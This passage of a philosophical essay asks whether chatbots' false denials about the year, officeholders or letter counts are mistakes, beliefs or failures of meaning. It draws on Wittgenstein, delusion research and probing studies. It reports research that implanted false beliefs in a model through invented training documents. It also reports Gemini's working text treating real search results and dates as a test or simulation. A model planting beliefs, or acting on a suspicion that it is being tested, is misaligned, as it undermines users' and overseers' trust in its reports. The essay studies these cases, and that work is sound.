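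"Entirely incomprehensible" seems too strong if it means that the user can't tell what the sentence says. Husk, the video maker who heard ChatGPT Voice claim that "seventeen" contains three e's, understood the claim well enough to contradict it. It is nothing like "2+2 at 3 o'clock equals 4", which Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard give as an example of plain gibberish. A weaker reading fits better. Wittgenstein says that he would not understand someone who doubted whether the earth had existed a hundred years ago, because he would not know what such a person would still count as evidence. Husk was in much the same position once the chatbot had spelled the word correctly and kept to its answer, since he understood the claim but had no idea what could count against it.

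Whether an output is an irregularity may also depend on what users have come to expect. Wittgenstein remarks that if people often found that they had not been competent to judge, the character of the language-game would change completely. Language models are now so well known for miscounting letters that people use letter counting as a test. This kind of false statement would be very alarming from a person, but it increasingly has a place in the practice of using chatbots. Calling it an irregularity may therefore become less apt, even if nothing changes inside the systems.

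Ariso and Bannister conclude that the most trustworthy AI systems may be those that recognise the limits of their knowledge, rather than those whose output seems perfect. This is good advice for a system whose training text ends in 2024, which could say that it doesn't know today's date. But it applies better to errors than to irregularities. ChatGPT Voice had just named all nine letters in "seventeen" when it miscounted them, so it was not at the limit of its knowledge.

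### Can a chatbot have basic certainties?

For most adults the current year is a basic certainty, and doctors ask patients what year it is to find out whether they are confused. But many people write the old year on forms in early January, and a prisoner who had spent a long time alone could be wrong by more than a year and still be of sound mind. Wittgenstein says a mistake is impossible only in normal circumstances, which we can recognise but can't describe precisely.

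A chatbot with no date in its system instructions is more like the prisoner than the patient, because it has no record of the time since its training cutoff. It should take for granted that some unknown amount of time has passed and treat the year as something to find out.

Gemini 3 did the reverse by using its claim about the year to dismiss Karpathy's articles and images as fakes, although he meant them as a test of that claim. According to Wittgenstein, the same proposition can be tested by experience at one time and used as a rule for testing other things at another. He describes the same way of reasoning as Gemini 3's in remark 361, where he imagines saying that God has taught him that this is his foot. He would then have to regard anything that seemed to conflict with this as deception.

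The year therefore functioned as a basic certainty in that conversation, although it was poorly suited to be one. This doesn't mean that Gemini 3 has basic certainties in the way that people do. For Wittgenstein, giving reasons ends in a way of acting. He doesn't check that he has two feet before he gets up from a chair, for example. He wants to regard this kind of certainty as a form of life, though he says he has put that badly, and as "something animal". A chatbot has no body and has not grown up among people who act this way, so much of what Wittgenstein describes can't apply to it.

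Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard write that some conditions of intelligible talk come from convention, while others are natural or come through enculturation or repeated exposure. They are discussing people, but repeated exposure is also a fair description of pre-training. People hardly ever write that furniture stays where it is when everyone leaves the room, but they assume it in nearly everything they write. A model that learns to continue such writing will produce text that assumes it too.

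How far this applies depends on a dispute among Wittgenstein's interpreters over whether basic certainties are propositions, which can be true or false. Moyal-Sharrock argues that they are not, and Pritchard disagrees. If she is right, and basic certainties are closer to ways of acting, then a system that mostly produces text has a weak claim to having any. If they are propositions, a system could perhaps have one by relying on it in everything it produces.

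We can distinguish errors from irregularities without settling whether an AI system takes anything for granted, because its statement can still violate what the user takes for granted. But calling a denial an irregularity in this sense mainly describes its effect on the listener and leaves open what went wrong in the system.

### The grounds test applied

A sceptic will object to applying the grounds test to a language model. A ground is supposed to count in favour of an answer, not merely cause it, and the sceptic will say that training text only causes the model's output. On this view, the model never has grounds for an answer, so all its answers fail the test, whether true or false.

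The second half of remark 74 offers a way to avoid this problem. An observer can check whether a false statement fits with what the system otherwise gets right by comparing its outputs, without first deciding whether the system has reasons. This test is weaker than the one Wittgenstein had in mind, but it still distinguishes between the incidents.

By this test, Gemini 3 made an ordinary mistake when it told Karpathy that the year was not 2025. Its training text ended in 2024 and its instructions may have given no current date, so the answer fitted well with the information it had. A well-informed person who had read nothing later, and didn't know how long ago he had stopped reading, might say the same. The model also changed its answer after searching the web, much as Wittgenstein would change his mind about the battle if he found a different date in a recognised history.

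The replies in between are harder to classify. They were consistent with the first answer, since someone who is sure that it is 2024 has to explain away a newspaper from 2025. But almost any statement can be made to fit if the speaker adds enough new falsehoods, and people with delusions are often good at this. The test is whether the statement fits with what the speaker gets right. Each time Gemini 3 called a genuine article a forgery, its claim about the year depended more on other false claims and less on anything true. A mistake can therefore turn into something stranger during an argument, even if the original claim stays the same.

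Bing's denial of the year in 2023 looks similar, but under the test it is harder to count as an intelligible mistake. Bing had already given the correct date, so no missing information could explain the denial. Two chatbots can therefore deny the same sort of fact when only one of them has made an intelligible mistake.

The letter count is the least like an ordinary mistake. At first, "three" might have been a slip like those people make when they answer too quickly. Wittgenstein notes that asking someone whether he has made a slip amounts to telling him to think again. Husk did the equivalent several times, but the chatbot's answer stayed the same. Whatever caused the wrong count, nothing the chatbot said in favour of it was true, and its own correct spelling of the word was evidence against it.

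In a similar arithmetical case, Wittgenstein says that he can't be making a mistake about twelve times twelve being 144. He might later say that he had been confused, but not that he had been mistaken. The same seems right for someone who spells out "seventeen" with four e's and calls it three. But "confused" is vague. It could mean that the system has not mastered the word "three" or the practice of counting, or that some part of it malfunctioned, and the grounds test does not distinguish between these.

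Most denials about officeholders are more like Gemini 3's first answer. Eric Adams was still mayor of New York and Nicolás Maduro was still in power in Venezuela at the end of 2025, so text from before 2026 could not show that either had left office. The test is less useful for judging how chatbots responded when users objected, because it is often unclear whether the chatbot had access to any evidence besides the user's word.

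### The same dispute about human delusions

Philosophers and psychiatrists have made similar arguments about people. In Capgras delusion, a patient insists that someone close to him, often his wife, has been replaced by an impostor who looks exactly like her. Neither her memories of their life together nor his family's testimony can persuade him otherwise. On a widely held explanation, he still recognises her face but no longer has the feeling that normally comes with seeing someone familiar. The missing feeling is a cause of what he says, and it may also be a kind of reason for it, though a very poor one for such an extraordinary conclusion.

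The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti argues in *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009) that patients believe their delusions. Critics say that delusions are too irrational to be beliefs, because patients ignore evidence, contradict themselves and often fail to act on what they say. Bortolotti replies that ordinary beliefs have the same faults. People keep superstitions and prejudices despite strong evidence, and hold views that conflict with one another, but these still count as beliefs.

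Others think the patient's behaviour is evidence against belief. A man who thought an impostor had taken his wife's place would surely look for his wife or call the police, and many patients do neither. Some live peacefully with the supposed impostor, although others become hostile or violent. The psychiatrist Germán Berrios described delusions as "empty speech acts", which look like statements of belief but do not express one. The philosopher Gregory Currie has suggested that the patient imagines his wife is an impostor and mistakes this for believing it.

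John Campbell raised a different possibility in a 2001 paper, the one closest to Wittgenstein. People normally decide whether a woman is the person they knew before by things like her memories and where she has been. If a patient gives no weight to any of this, it becomes unclear what he means when he says, "That is not my wife." Campbell also compared delusions to Wittgenstein's hinges, because the patient judges the evidence by the delusion instead of testing the delusion against the evidence. A natural reply is that the patient uses the word "wife" correctly in the rest of his conversation. Any hostility he shows toward the woman in his kitchen is also easier to understand if he means what he seems to mean.

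Each of these views has a counterpart for chatbots, but some of the arguments carry over better than others. Bortolotti's reply shows that someone can believe something while ignoring good evidence against it, so Gemini 3's dismissal of Karpathy's articles doesn't prove that it had no belief about the year. But her argument concerns people, who plainly have many other beliefs, and part of the dispute about chatbots is whether they have any beliefs at all.

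Campbell's argument does not assume this, since it concerns how someone uses words. People normally settle how many e's a word contains by going through its letters. ChatGPT Voice did this without settling the question, which gives some reason to doubt whether its "three" meant three. One conversation about one word is weak evidence for this, and it would matter a good deal whether the same system could count the letters in other words or the chairs in a story.

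Psychiatry also shows that a sincere denial can both express a belief and result from a malfunction. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in the light of conflicting evidence, and it treats them as symptoms of disorder. A psychiatrist who accepts this definition can say both that a patient believes his wife is an impostor and that something has gone wrong with him. Similarly, finding the fault behind a chatbot's denial would not show that the chatbot did not believe what it said.

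## When does a false statement express a belief?

Whether a chatbot can believe a falsehood, as a deluded patient may, depends on what a belief is.

Philosophers mostly agree that believing something takes more than being ready to say it. A woman who believes that it is raining will also take an umbrella, expect the washing on the line to be wet and be surprised to see a dry pavement. Some philosophers hold that the belief is just this pattern in her behaviour, while others look for a state inside her that produces the pattern.

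### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett liked the example of a chess computer. The easiest way to predict its next move is to suppose that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a sensible move. Dennett's view, a form of interpretationism, was that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and desires. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote a more exact version by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. On this version, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

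A stopped clock is predictable but has no beliefs. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, therefore insists that a system has beliefs only if we can predict its behaviour by considering what a rational agent would think and do with the same information. He points out that we can make any behaviour look rational by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs. An interpreter therefore needs some standard for what the system ought to believe in its situation.

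This standard allows for false beliefs. An agent that had read nothing written after 2024, and had no clock or calendar, might reasonably conclude that it was 2024. If we suppose that Gemini 3 believed this, we can predict that it would call a newspaper from 2025 a fake. The same approach works badly for Bing's chatbot in 2023, which gave the correct date and then said that date came before December 2022, because no ordinary belief about the date would lead a rational agent to say both things.

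The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to have enough of the dispositions people associate with believing it. These include dispositions to act, to draw conclusions and to have feelings such as surprise. Someone can have some of them and lack others. In Schwitzgebel's example, a professor called Juliet sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, yet is surprised whenever a black student says something clever. He thinks she is in between believing and not believing that the races are equally intelligent, and that it is wrong to insist on one or the other.

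Many chatbot denials may be in-between cases too. A chatbot could insist that it is 2024 and then work out someone's age as if it were 2026. It would have one of the dispositions that go with believing it is 2024 and lack another. Chatbots probably also lack the feelings on Schwitzgebel's list, so even a very consistent one would only partly fit the human pattern. How much this matters depends on why we want to know whether a chatbot believes something. If we want to predict what it will say about dates, the missing feelings make little difference.

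### Belief as a state inside the system

Many philosophers think that a belief is an internal state that represents the world as being a certain way and helps cause behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models meet five conditions that theories of this kind have placed on representation. The internal states must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in sensible reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and come from a process of selection, which training arguably is.

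Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers then trained probes, which are separate programs that predict a fact from the numbers a model computes internally. The probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The model had been predicting moves partly by keeping track of the board.

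Goldstein and Levinstein say that to have a belief, a system needs stable dispositions to act as well as a representation. They find the evidence for such dispositions in language models suggestive but inconclusive.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

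- **Accuracy:** when a probe reads the representation, most of the results should be true on subjects where we would expect the model to be right.
- **Coherence:** the representation should be roughly consistent. If the model represents "Paris is in France" as true, it should represent "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence should make no difference.
- **Uniformity:** the same representation should work across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
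- **Use:** the model should rely on the representation in producing its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, because we need to start with cases where we know what the model probably believes. With a speaker of an unknown language, we would likewise listen to what she says about the chairs in the room before asking her about monetary policy. Once a probe works on settled facts, researchers can use it to look for mistaken beliefs.

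A probe's accuracy alone can mislead, as Herrmann and Levinstein showed in earlier work. They examined probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true, but that nobody had tested on sentences containing "not". When they added such sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

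Familiarity is a particular problem when a probe tests for beliefs about the current year. Much of a model's training text may treat 2024 as the present, so the probe could respond to "It is 2024" because the sentence is familiar. To rule this out, researchers would have to check that the same probe rejects familiar falsehoods, such as popular myths.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four requirements. They attached probes to the main stream of numbers running through a model and to its attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. In large models, the probes distinguished true statements from false ones well. When the researchers shifted the internal numbers along the directions the probes had found, the models' behaviour reliably changed, which is evidence of use. Probes trained on varied material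 also worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs according to some standard theories, including an undemanding kind of functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that reading beliefs off a model's internal states is too fragile unless behaviour supports the result. Herrmann and Levinstein, by contrast, doubt that anyone can find a model's stable beliefs from behaviour alone, because a model mostly produces text and cannot really win or lose a bet. The two kinds of evidence are strongest together, but researchers usually have only behaviour to go on for deployed chatbots. For example, outside researchers cannot attach probes to Gemini 3 because Google has not released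 its parameters.

### Doubts about machine belief

Murray Shanahan doubts that a bare model has beliefs, since it only predicts how text continues. Herrmann and Levinstein reply, fairly convincingly, that this confuses what a system's training rewards with how the system achieves it. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, not for knowing the truth, but getting things right often helped them leave more. A model might likewise predict text better by keeping track of what is true.

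*Are language models rational?* (2024) raises a harder problem. It sets out an argument that a belief is a state whose standard of correctness is truth. A model's internal states, by contrast, are correct if they help it to model its training text. If that text treats 2024 as the present, a state that leads the model to say "2024" is correct by that standard, and so would not be a false belief.

This may be right about a model that has only been pre-trained. But developers then fine-tune chatbots partly for factual accuracy, which gives their internal states another standard to meet. The argument therefore depends on how much fine-tuning changes the model, and it gets weaker as developers reward correct answers more heavily.

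A model may also have a fact stored in its parameters without using it in conversation. ChatGPT's denial in January 2026 that Donald Trump was president may be an example, if Republic World was right about which model produced it. People also fail to recall things they know, but they usually recognise them when reminded. If a system rejects the reminder too, we have some reason to say that the stored fact is not one of its beliefs, at least in that conversation.

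One response to all these doubts is to require less for belief. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends the hypothesis that language models sometimes have "metaphysically leaner" mental states than people do. On this view, a model has a belief if it has a state that plays the right functional role, even without conscious experience or the rich connections of a human mind. This seems the most useful sense of belief for studying false denials, where the important question is whether one false assumption explains many of the chatbot's answers.

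### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder turned this into an experiment. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three areas. Some cases described a patient, and the unknown fact was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. Others asked about one player's role in Werewolf, a party game in which players try to find out which of them is secretly the werewolf. The rest described two versions of a social science experiment and asked which had produced the higher result.

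Each model answered 16 questions about every case. One asked for a probability as a number, and two asked the model to choose from five levels of likelihood. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out. Twelve of these specified when the model should act, in one of three equivalent ways. For example, a model might be told to act if the probability was above 20 per cent, that missing a real case was four times as bad as a false alarm, or that acting was a bet that would win four points or lose one.

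If a model has a degree of belief about a case, it should affect all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder therefore assumed that a single hidden number, *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind each model's answers to a case. They assumed that the number the model gave as a probability would vary around *z*. For each decision *j*, they used this formula:

logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ · logit(*z*)

Here *a*ⱼ = 1 means that the model chooses to act, and the logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). Each question has its own *α*ⱼ and *β*ⱼ, which stay the same from case to case. Since *β*ⱼ must be positive, a higher degree of belief always makes action more likely. A larger *β*ⱼ makes the switch from not acting to acting sharper, and *α*ⱼ and *β*ⱼ together determine the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to do either.

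Suppose that this point is 20 per cent and *β*ⱼ is 3. Under this rule, the model will act about 8 per cent of the time if the probability it assigns, *z*, is 0.1, and about 95 per cent of the time if *z* is 0.4.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the formula's parameters from some of the cases and tested it on the others. In the test cases, they worked out *z* from a model's probability answers and used it to predict the model's decisions, then did the reverse. A single number could not have predicted the model's answers if they had nothing in common.

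For the most capable models, the formula usually put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and explained roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Its predictions were much worse for weaker models and broadly improved with general ability. Using two hidden numbers instead of one, or a more flexible formula, brought no detectable improvement.

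In a more demanding test, Smolin and Wilder estimated the formula from two areas and applied it to the third. They did the same with the three ways of describing a decision. The predictions remained highly accurate for the strongest models but got much worse for weaker ones.

Asking the best models directly for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all their other answers combined. Weaker models' stated probabilities were poorer guides, and their decisions often depended on the wording. For example, they might need a higher probability to act when the question called the action a bet. Smolin and Wilder don't think this rules out beliefs, because the answers still rose and fell with a common hidden number. They suggest that such models have degrees of belief but do not hold them directly as probabilities.

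This is good evidence that capable models have beliefs in the interpretationist sense, at least about questions like these. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a critic could accept every result and still deny that the hidden number is a belief. Their tasks were also narrow. Each had one unknown with two possible values, and the models gave isolated answers that nobody contradicted. The unknowns were uncertain, unlike facts that people can look up. Nobody has shown that one hidden number would predict what a chatbot says about the year while a user argues with it.

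### Falsehoods that researchers implanted

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to give a model false beliefs. They chose 24 falsehoods, including that cakes are normally baked at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They mostly used Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose parameters Meta has published, and compared three methods: describing the falsehood persuasively in the system instructions, changing selected parameters directly, and training the model further on 40,000 invented documents that treated the falsehood as true. They mixed these documents, which included news stories, textbooks and academic papers, with the same number of ordinary web pages.

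They then tested whether the model had done more than learn a sentence. They asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. They told it that someone had trained it on something false and asked what it really believed. They also had another model argue against the falsehood for four turns.

The model with the persuasive instructions used the falsehood in many tasks but often gave it up under pressure. Changing parameters directly rarely affected more than one aspect of what the model said. Training on the invented documents worked much better. Models trained this way used the false temperature in their code and defended it in debate, citing supporting details from the documents. When the researchers repeated the method with a model built for longer reasoning, more reasoning made almost no difference. The model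 rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early in its working text.

A false statement can therefore be as well connected to a model's other answers as a true one. A model that argues well for a false statement and refuses to reconsider it may have something very like a belief, and in this experiment that behavior was partly a sign of one.

The method worked less well for falsehoods that conflict with basic knowledge. A model trained on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the false law to solve physics problems. But it could identify the law as false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it. Schwitzgebel would probably call this an in-between case.

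The researchers found a similar difference inside a smaller model, using probes designed to separate the implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes identified most of the implausible falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about recent events before it. Slocum and colleagues warn that distinguishing an implanted statement from a genuine one doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The probe may have been responding to the invented documents' wording, which expressed surprise more often than ordinary web pages do.

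The denials about Nicolás Maduro and Zohran Mamdani also concern events after the cutoff, or at least recent ones. A model can hold falsehoods of this kind in much the same way as it holds knowledge. Nobody had to implant them, because "Maduro is president of Venezuela" was true when people wrote the training text. ChatGPT also argued as a believer might when the blogger challenged it in April 2026, drawing on other supposed facts such as the lack of any emergency session at the United Nations.

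The claim that "seventeen" has three e's is more like the inverse cube law, since it contradicts the model's other knowledge. The experiment suggests that such a claim would be fragile, but ChatGPT Voice kept to it throughout. A well-rooted belief is therefore a less likely explanation for that denial than for the others.

### Did Gemini 3 believe that it was 2024?

Andrej Karpathy's argument with Gemini 3 about what year it was took place in one conversation, and someone who denies a fact in an argument may just be defending what they have already said. The case for a belief is stronger if the same false assumption affects the model's answers to people who never brought up the year.

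In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the blogger jefftk (2026) describes using Gemini 3.0 Pro at work and reading the working text behind its answers. In February 2026 he asked it who led the Department of War, and it correctly named Pete Hegseth. But it had written in its working text that the news reports it found came from 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term, which "screams alternate reality or satire to me".

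jefftk found the same thing with other questions. When he asked about an episode of a talk show hosted by the vice president, Gemini's working text described the search results as "almost certainly simulated". The system instructions gave the date as 12 February 2026, which the model treated as further evidence that someone was testing it. It then planned to answer as if the results described "current reality". When he asked about the most surprising events of 2026, it considered whether the user wanted predictions or the system clock was wrong. He adds that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end.

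All of this makes sense if the model took the present to be about 2024 and tried to give users the answers they wanted within what it regarded as a fiction. This would also explain why it told Karpathy that his articles were forgeries. An interpretationist would count this as a fairly good case for belief, since the false assumption explains both the wrong answers and the odd way the model reached correct ones.

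It also has the strange consequence that a system's false reply can more plausibly express what it believes than a true one. Gemini correctly told jefftk who led the Department of War, but that reply may not have expressed a belief, just as an actor's line can happen to be accurate. Its claim to Karpathy that it was not 2025 was false but apparently sincere.

The working text was often tentative, with phrases like "my current hypothesis", so the belief may have been weaker than the denials to Karpathy suggest. Working text is also an imperfect record of what drives an answer. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of options and say which feature had mattered most. The choices followed a predictable pattern, but the stated reasons only partly matched it. What Gemini does with dates is therefore better evidence of its beliefs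 than how it explains itself.

Users of Google's developer forum have described some effects of this kind. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, one user recalls asking for help with a problem on a company network. The model kept attributing the problem to a wrong date on the machines, and the user searched for the fault before realising that the model had the year wrong. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, another user describes a Gemini coding agent that was helping to convert a website and offered to add links as references. The links led nowhere, and the agent then explained why it thought 2026 was in the future. The ordinary Gemini app gave the user working links to current pages. The network problem is the clearer example of a false year affecting other work, because language models also invent links when the subject is in the past.

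Some mistakes about the date are harder to explain as beliefs. In another forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, a user quotes the model's comments on a long document. The model gave the current date as 3 April 2025 but objected that the document described fires in January 2025 as past events. It also listed sources from March 2025 as coming from the future. A belief that it was April 2025 would not explain these objections, and a belief that it was 2024 would not explain why the model gave April 2025 as the current date. As with Bing's denial, this looks more like a failure to use a date consistently than a false belief about the date.

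### When stubbornness is reasonable

If Gemini 3 did believe that it was 2024, its refusal to accept Karpathy's articles may have been less irrational than it looked. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for changing a degree of belief in the light of evidence, shows why. Suppose a system starts with a 5 per cent probability that the year is 2025, and a user then shows it articles dated 2025. The system puts the probability of seeing such articles at 90 per cent if the year is 2025 and 30 per cent if it is not, because a user playing a trick might well have forged them.

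The probability that it is 2025 is now

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 0.14.

The articles have almost tripled the probability, but the system should still think that the user is probably tricking it. The system then runs its own search and finds news from 2025. It puts the probability of finding such news at 0.9 if it is 2025 and 0.001 if it is not, since the user could hardly have planted the results. The probability that it is 2025 rises to about 99 per cent. The system has followed the same rule throughout, even though it seemed unwilling to change its mind after seeing the articles and then did so after the search.

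These numbers are invented, and small changes to the assumptions make a large difference:

| Probability that it is 2025 before the evidence | Evidence | Probability of the evidence if it is 2025 | Probability if it is not | Probability that it is 2025 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Articles from the user | 0.9 | 0.3 | 14% |
| 14% | A search result that would be hard to fake | 0.9 | 0.001 | 99% |
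| 14% | A search result that may be part of a test | 0.9 | 0.3 | 32% |
| 80% | Articles from the user | 0.9 | 0.3 | 92% |

The example fits Karpathy's story well, since Gemini rejected his articles and then accepted what it found with the search tool. It can also explain what jefftk saw. If a system suspects that someone is simulating its search results, it has little reason to trust those results more than a user's articles, so it could keep searching and still treat 2026 as a scenario.

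*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) describes a test of 16 models on factual questions that came with a statement of what someone believed. Larger models, and those trained to follow instructions, tended to go along with the statement less than smaller models and those with only pre-training. Giving less weight to what users say is usually an advantage, because users are often wrong. But when the user is right and the model's information is out of date, the same tendency makes a false belief harder to correct.

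But the calculation does not excuse everything that Gemini did. A system that followed Bayes' theorem would have become less confident after seeing the articles, and Karpathy's account gives no sign that Gemini did. Such a system also would not have found "dead giveaways" of forgery in genuine pages. Three independent articles would together raise the probability from 5 to about 59 per cent. They count for less if one person could have forged them all, but such a forgery becomes less likely as the evidence gets more varied and detailed.

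The weakest assumption is the starting probability of 5 per cent. Companies release a model months after its training cutoff, and people keep using it for months or years. A system that took this into account would expect the present to be later than anything it had read. If it had started with an 80 per cent probability that 2025 had arrived, Karpathy's articles alone would have raised that to 92 per cent. On the belief diagnosis, therefore, Gemini's central mistake was to treat the end of its training text as the present, and its suspicion of the user followed naturally.

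### Who holds the belief?

The name in "Gemini 3 believed that it was 2024" could refer to the model, meaning the parameters that all users share. It could also refer to an instance, which is the model together with the text of a particular conversation, or to a persona, which is the character that the system adopts in its replies, such as a helpful assistant or a villain in a story.

Smolin and Wilder tested how much a model's answers depend on the instance. They had two models reason about a case five separate times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. The models' views therefore developed as they reasoned, and two instances could reach different views. Answers from one instance still helped predict those of another in most of the tests, as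 we would expect if much of their outlook came from the same parameters.

On this evidence, it makes sense to say that the Gemini model tended to assume it was 2024, and that each instance started with this assumption but could lose it. Karpathy persuaded one instance that the year was different, but this did not change the model's parameters, so the next user would have encountered a new instance with the old assumption.

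This also makes some apparent changes of mind less puzzling. ChatGPT admitted to Abe Gurko that Mamdani was mayor of New York and later denied it again. If Gurko had opened a new conversation by then, the later denial came from a different instance, which had not seen his argument. If he was still in the same conversation, the later denial is much better evidence against a stable belief. ChatGPT's conflicting answers about Maduro came from different conversations, and possibly from different models and tools under one product name, so they do not show that any one system was incoherent.

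A false statement may also express the belief of a persona rather than of the model. Wilder asks whether a language model is better described as a platform that can simulate many agents, each with its own beliefs, or as one agent that keeps its own beliefs while playing characters. In its working text, Gemini treated the present as 2024 while preparing to speak for someone living in 2026, which seems to support the second description. But the narrator of the working text could be another persona. Developers could help settle this by giving the system quite different characters to play. If the wrong year persists, the assumption belongs to something those characters have in common, most likely the model.

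### Testing for a belief and correcting it

Asking a chatbot the year again and again is a poor test of belief, because it may just repeat its earlier answer. Testing whether it gives way under argument is not much better, since Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, talked some models out of affirming even that 2 + 2 = 4.

A better test uses questions that depend on the year without mentioning it. A user could ask how old someone born in January 2000 is, whether a passport that expired in mid-2025 is still valid, or how long ago the Paris Olympics took place. The questions should go to fresh instances, so that an earlier denial doesn't influence the answers. If the chatbot believes the year is 2024, its answers should all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors point to different years, or appear only when someone asks for the date, a false belief about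 the year explains little.

The test should continue after the chatbot accepts the correction. Someone who learns that he has the year wrong will also change his mind about people's ages and whether the passport is still valid. A chatbot that says "You're right, it is 2026" and still calls the passport valid has changed what it says about the year without changing the assumption behind its other answers.

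If a chatbot passes these tests, the remedy is better information from a source that it has reason to trust. Users can usually provide this by turning on web search instead of sending more screenshots. Developers can put the date in the system instructions and make sure the chatbot runs a search when a question depends on recent events. jefftk's examples show that this may not be enough, since Gemini had the date and the search results and still treated both as part of a test. Developers would then also have to train the model to assume that an unknown and possibly long time has passed since its training text ended, and to expect surprising news.

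## When does a denial show that the system does not command its words?

A speaker who knows the facts but uses the wrong words needs help with the language rather than better information, as Wittgenstein did when he called ash trees elms. People who think that a chatbot's denial is a failure of this kind may be making any of three claims. The strongest is that a chatbot's sentences mean nothing, so it never said anything false. A more moderate claim is that the sentences have meaning, but the system does not grasp what asserting them requires. The narrowest is that the system misapplies a particular word, such as "current", or a particular operation, such as counting.

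### Does the output mean anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend the boldest claim, that what language models produce is meaningless, however fluent it is. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has communicative intentions (intentions to convey something in particular), and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions.

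To support the premise about intentions, they imagine a woman called Sita who sees a baseball bat stuck in a window and mistakes it for the animal. She says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, and her listeners would naturally take her to mean that. Yet most people would say that Sita has said something false. The meaning of "bat" here seems to depend on what she intended.

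Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to unambiguous words. Any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages, so something has to connect the speaker to one set of conventions. The intention need not be conscious; a thought about the animal is enough if it explains why Sita says "bat".

They argue that models lack even this. A model works on numbers that stand for pieces of text, and the same kind of model can work on numbers that stand for images, brain scans or proteins. They say that nothing inside the model marks the numbers as language. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which subway line goes there and names it. A model has no memories of either place, only of which numbers tend to occur together.

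If this is right, ChatGPT did not deny anything when it produced the sentence "The current mayor of New York City is Eric Adams." Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that such output seems meaningful and that people can gain true beliefs from it, though presumably they can gain false ones too.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, start from three statements that cannot all be true:

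- Chatbot output is meaningful.
- Output is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions.
- Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that chatbot output is meaningful. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever regard ChatGPT as a full linguistic and cognitive agent, and hold that chatbots have communicative intentions. Stone and Stojnić accept that chatbot output is meaningful and that chatbots have no communicative intentions. They reject the idea that meaning requires intentions, which they think is false even of people.

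Suppose someone means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but, by a slip of the tongue, says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." Her sentence is false rather than meaningless, and it would lose her a point in a quiz. According to Stone and Stojnić, the word a speaker has used depends on which item the largely unconscious process of speech production selected and on the history connecting that item to earlier uses of the word. The word then has its ordinary meaning, whatever the speaker had in mind.

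A language model also selects words, using patterns it learned from how people use them, and Stone and Stojnić think this is enough. They compare it to a chess program, whose outputs count as chess moves even though the program lacks an intention to follow the rules.

The slip of the tongue is stronger evidence than Sita's bat. Stone and Stojnić can explain Sita's case by saying that her mind selected the word for the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a harder time explaining how a thought about cats could produce a false sentence about rats. They also claim that a model uses the same numbers for "bat" in either sense. That is true when the text enters the model, but the model then adjusts the numbers based on the surrounding words. As Stone and Stojnić explain, "racket" ends up with different numbers near "tennis" and near "din".

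Stone and Stojnić deliberately require little for words to have meaning. They conclude only that the chatbot produced a false English sentence about the mayor, not that it believes or asserts anything. Even if they are wrong and ChatGPT's words are meaningless, that would not explain the denial, because its correct answers would be meaningless too.

### Does the system represent anything as true?

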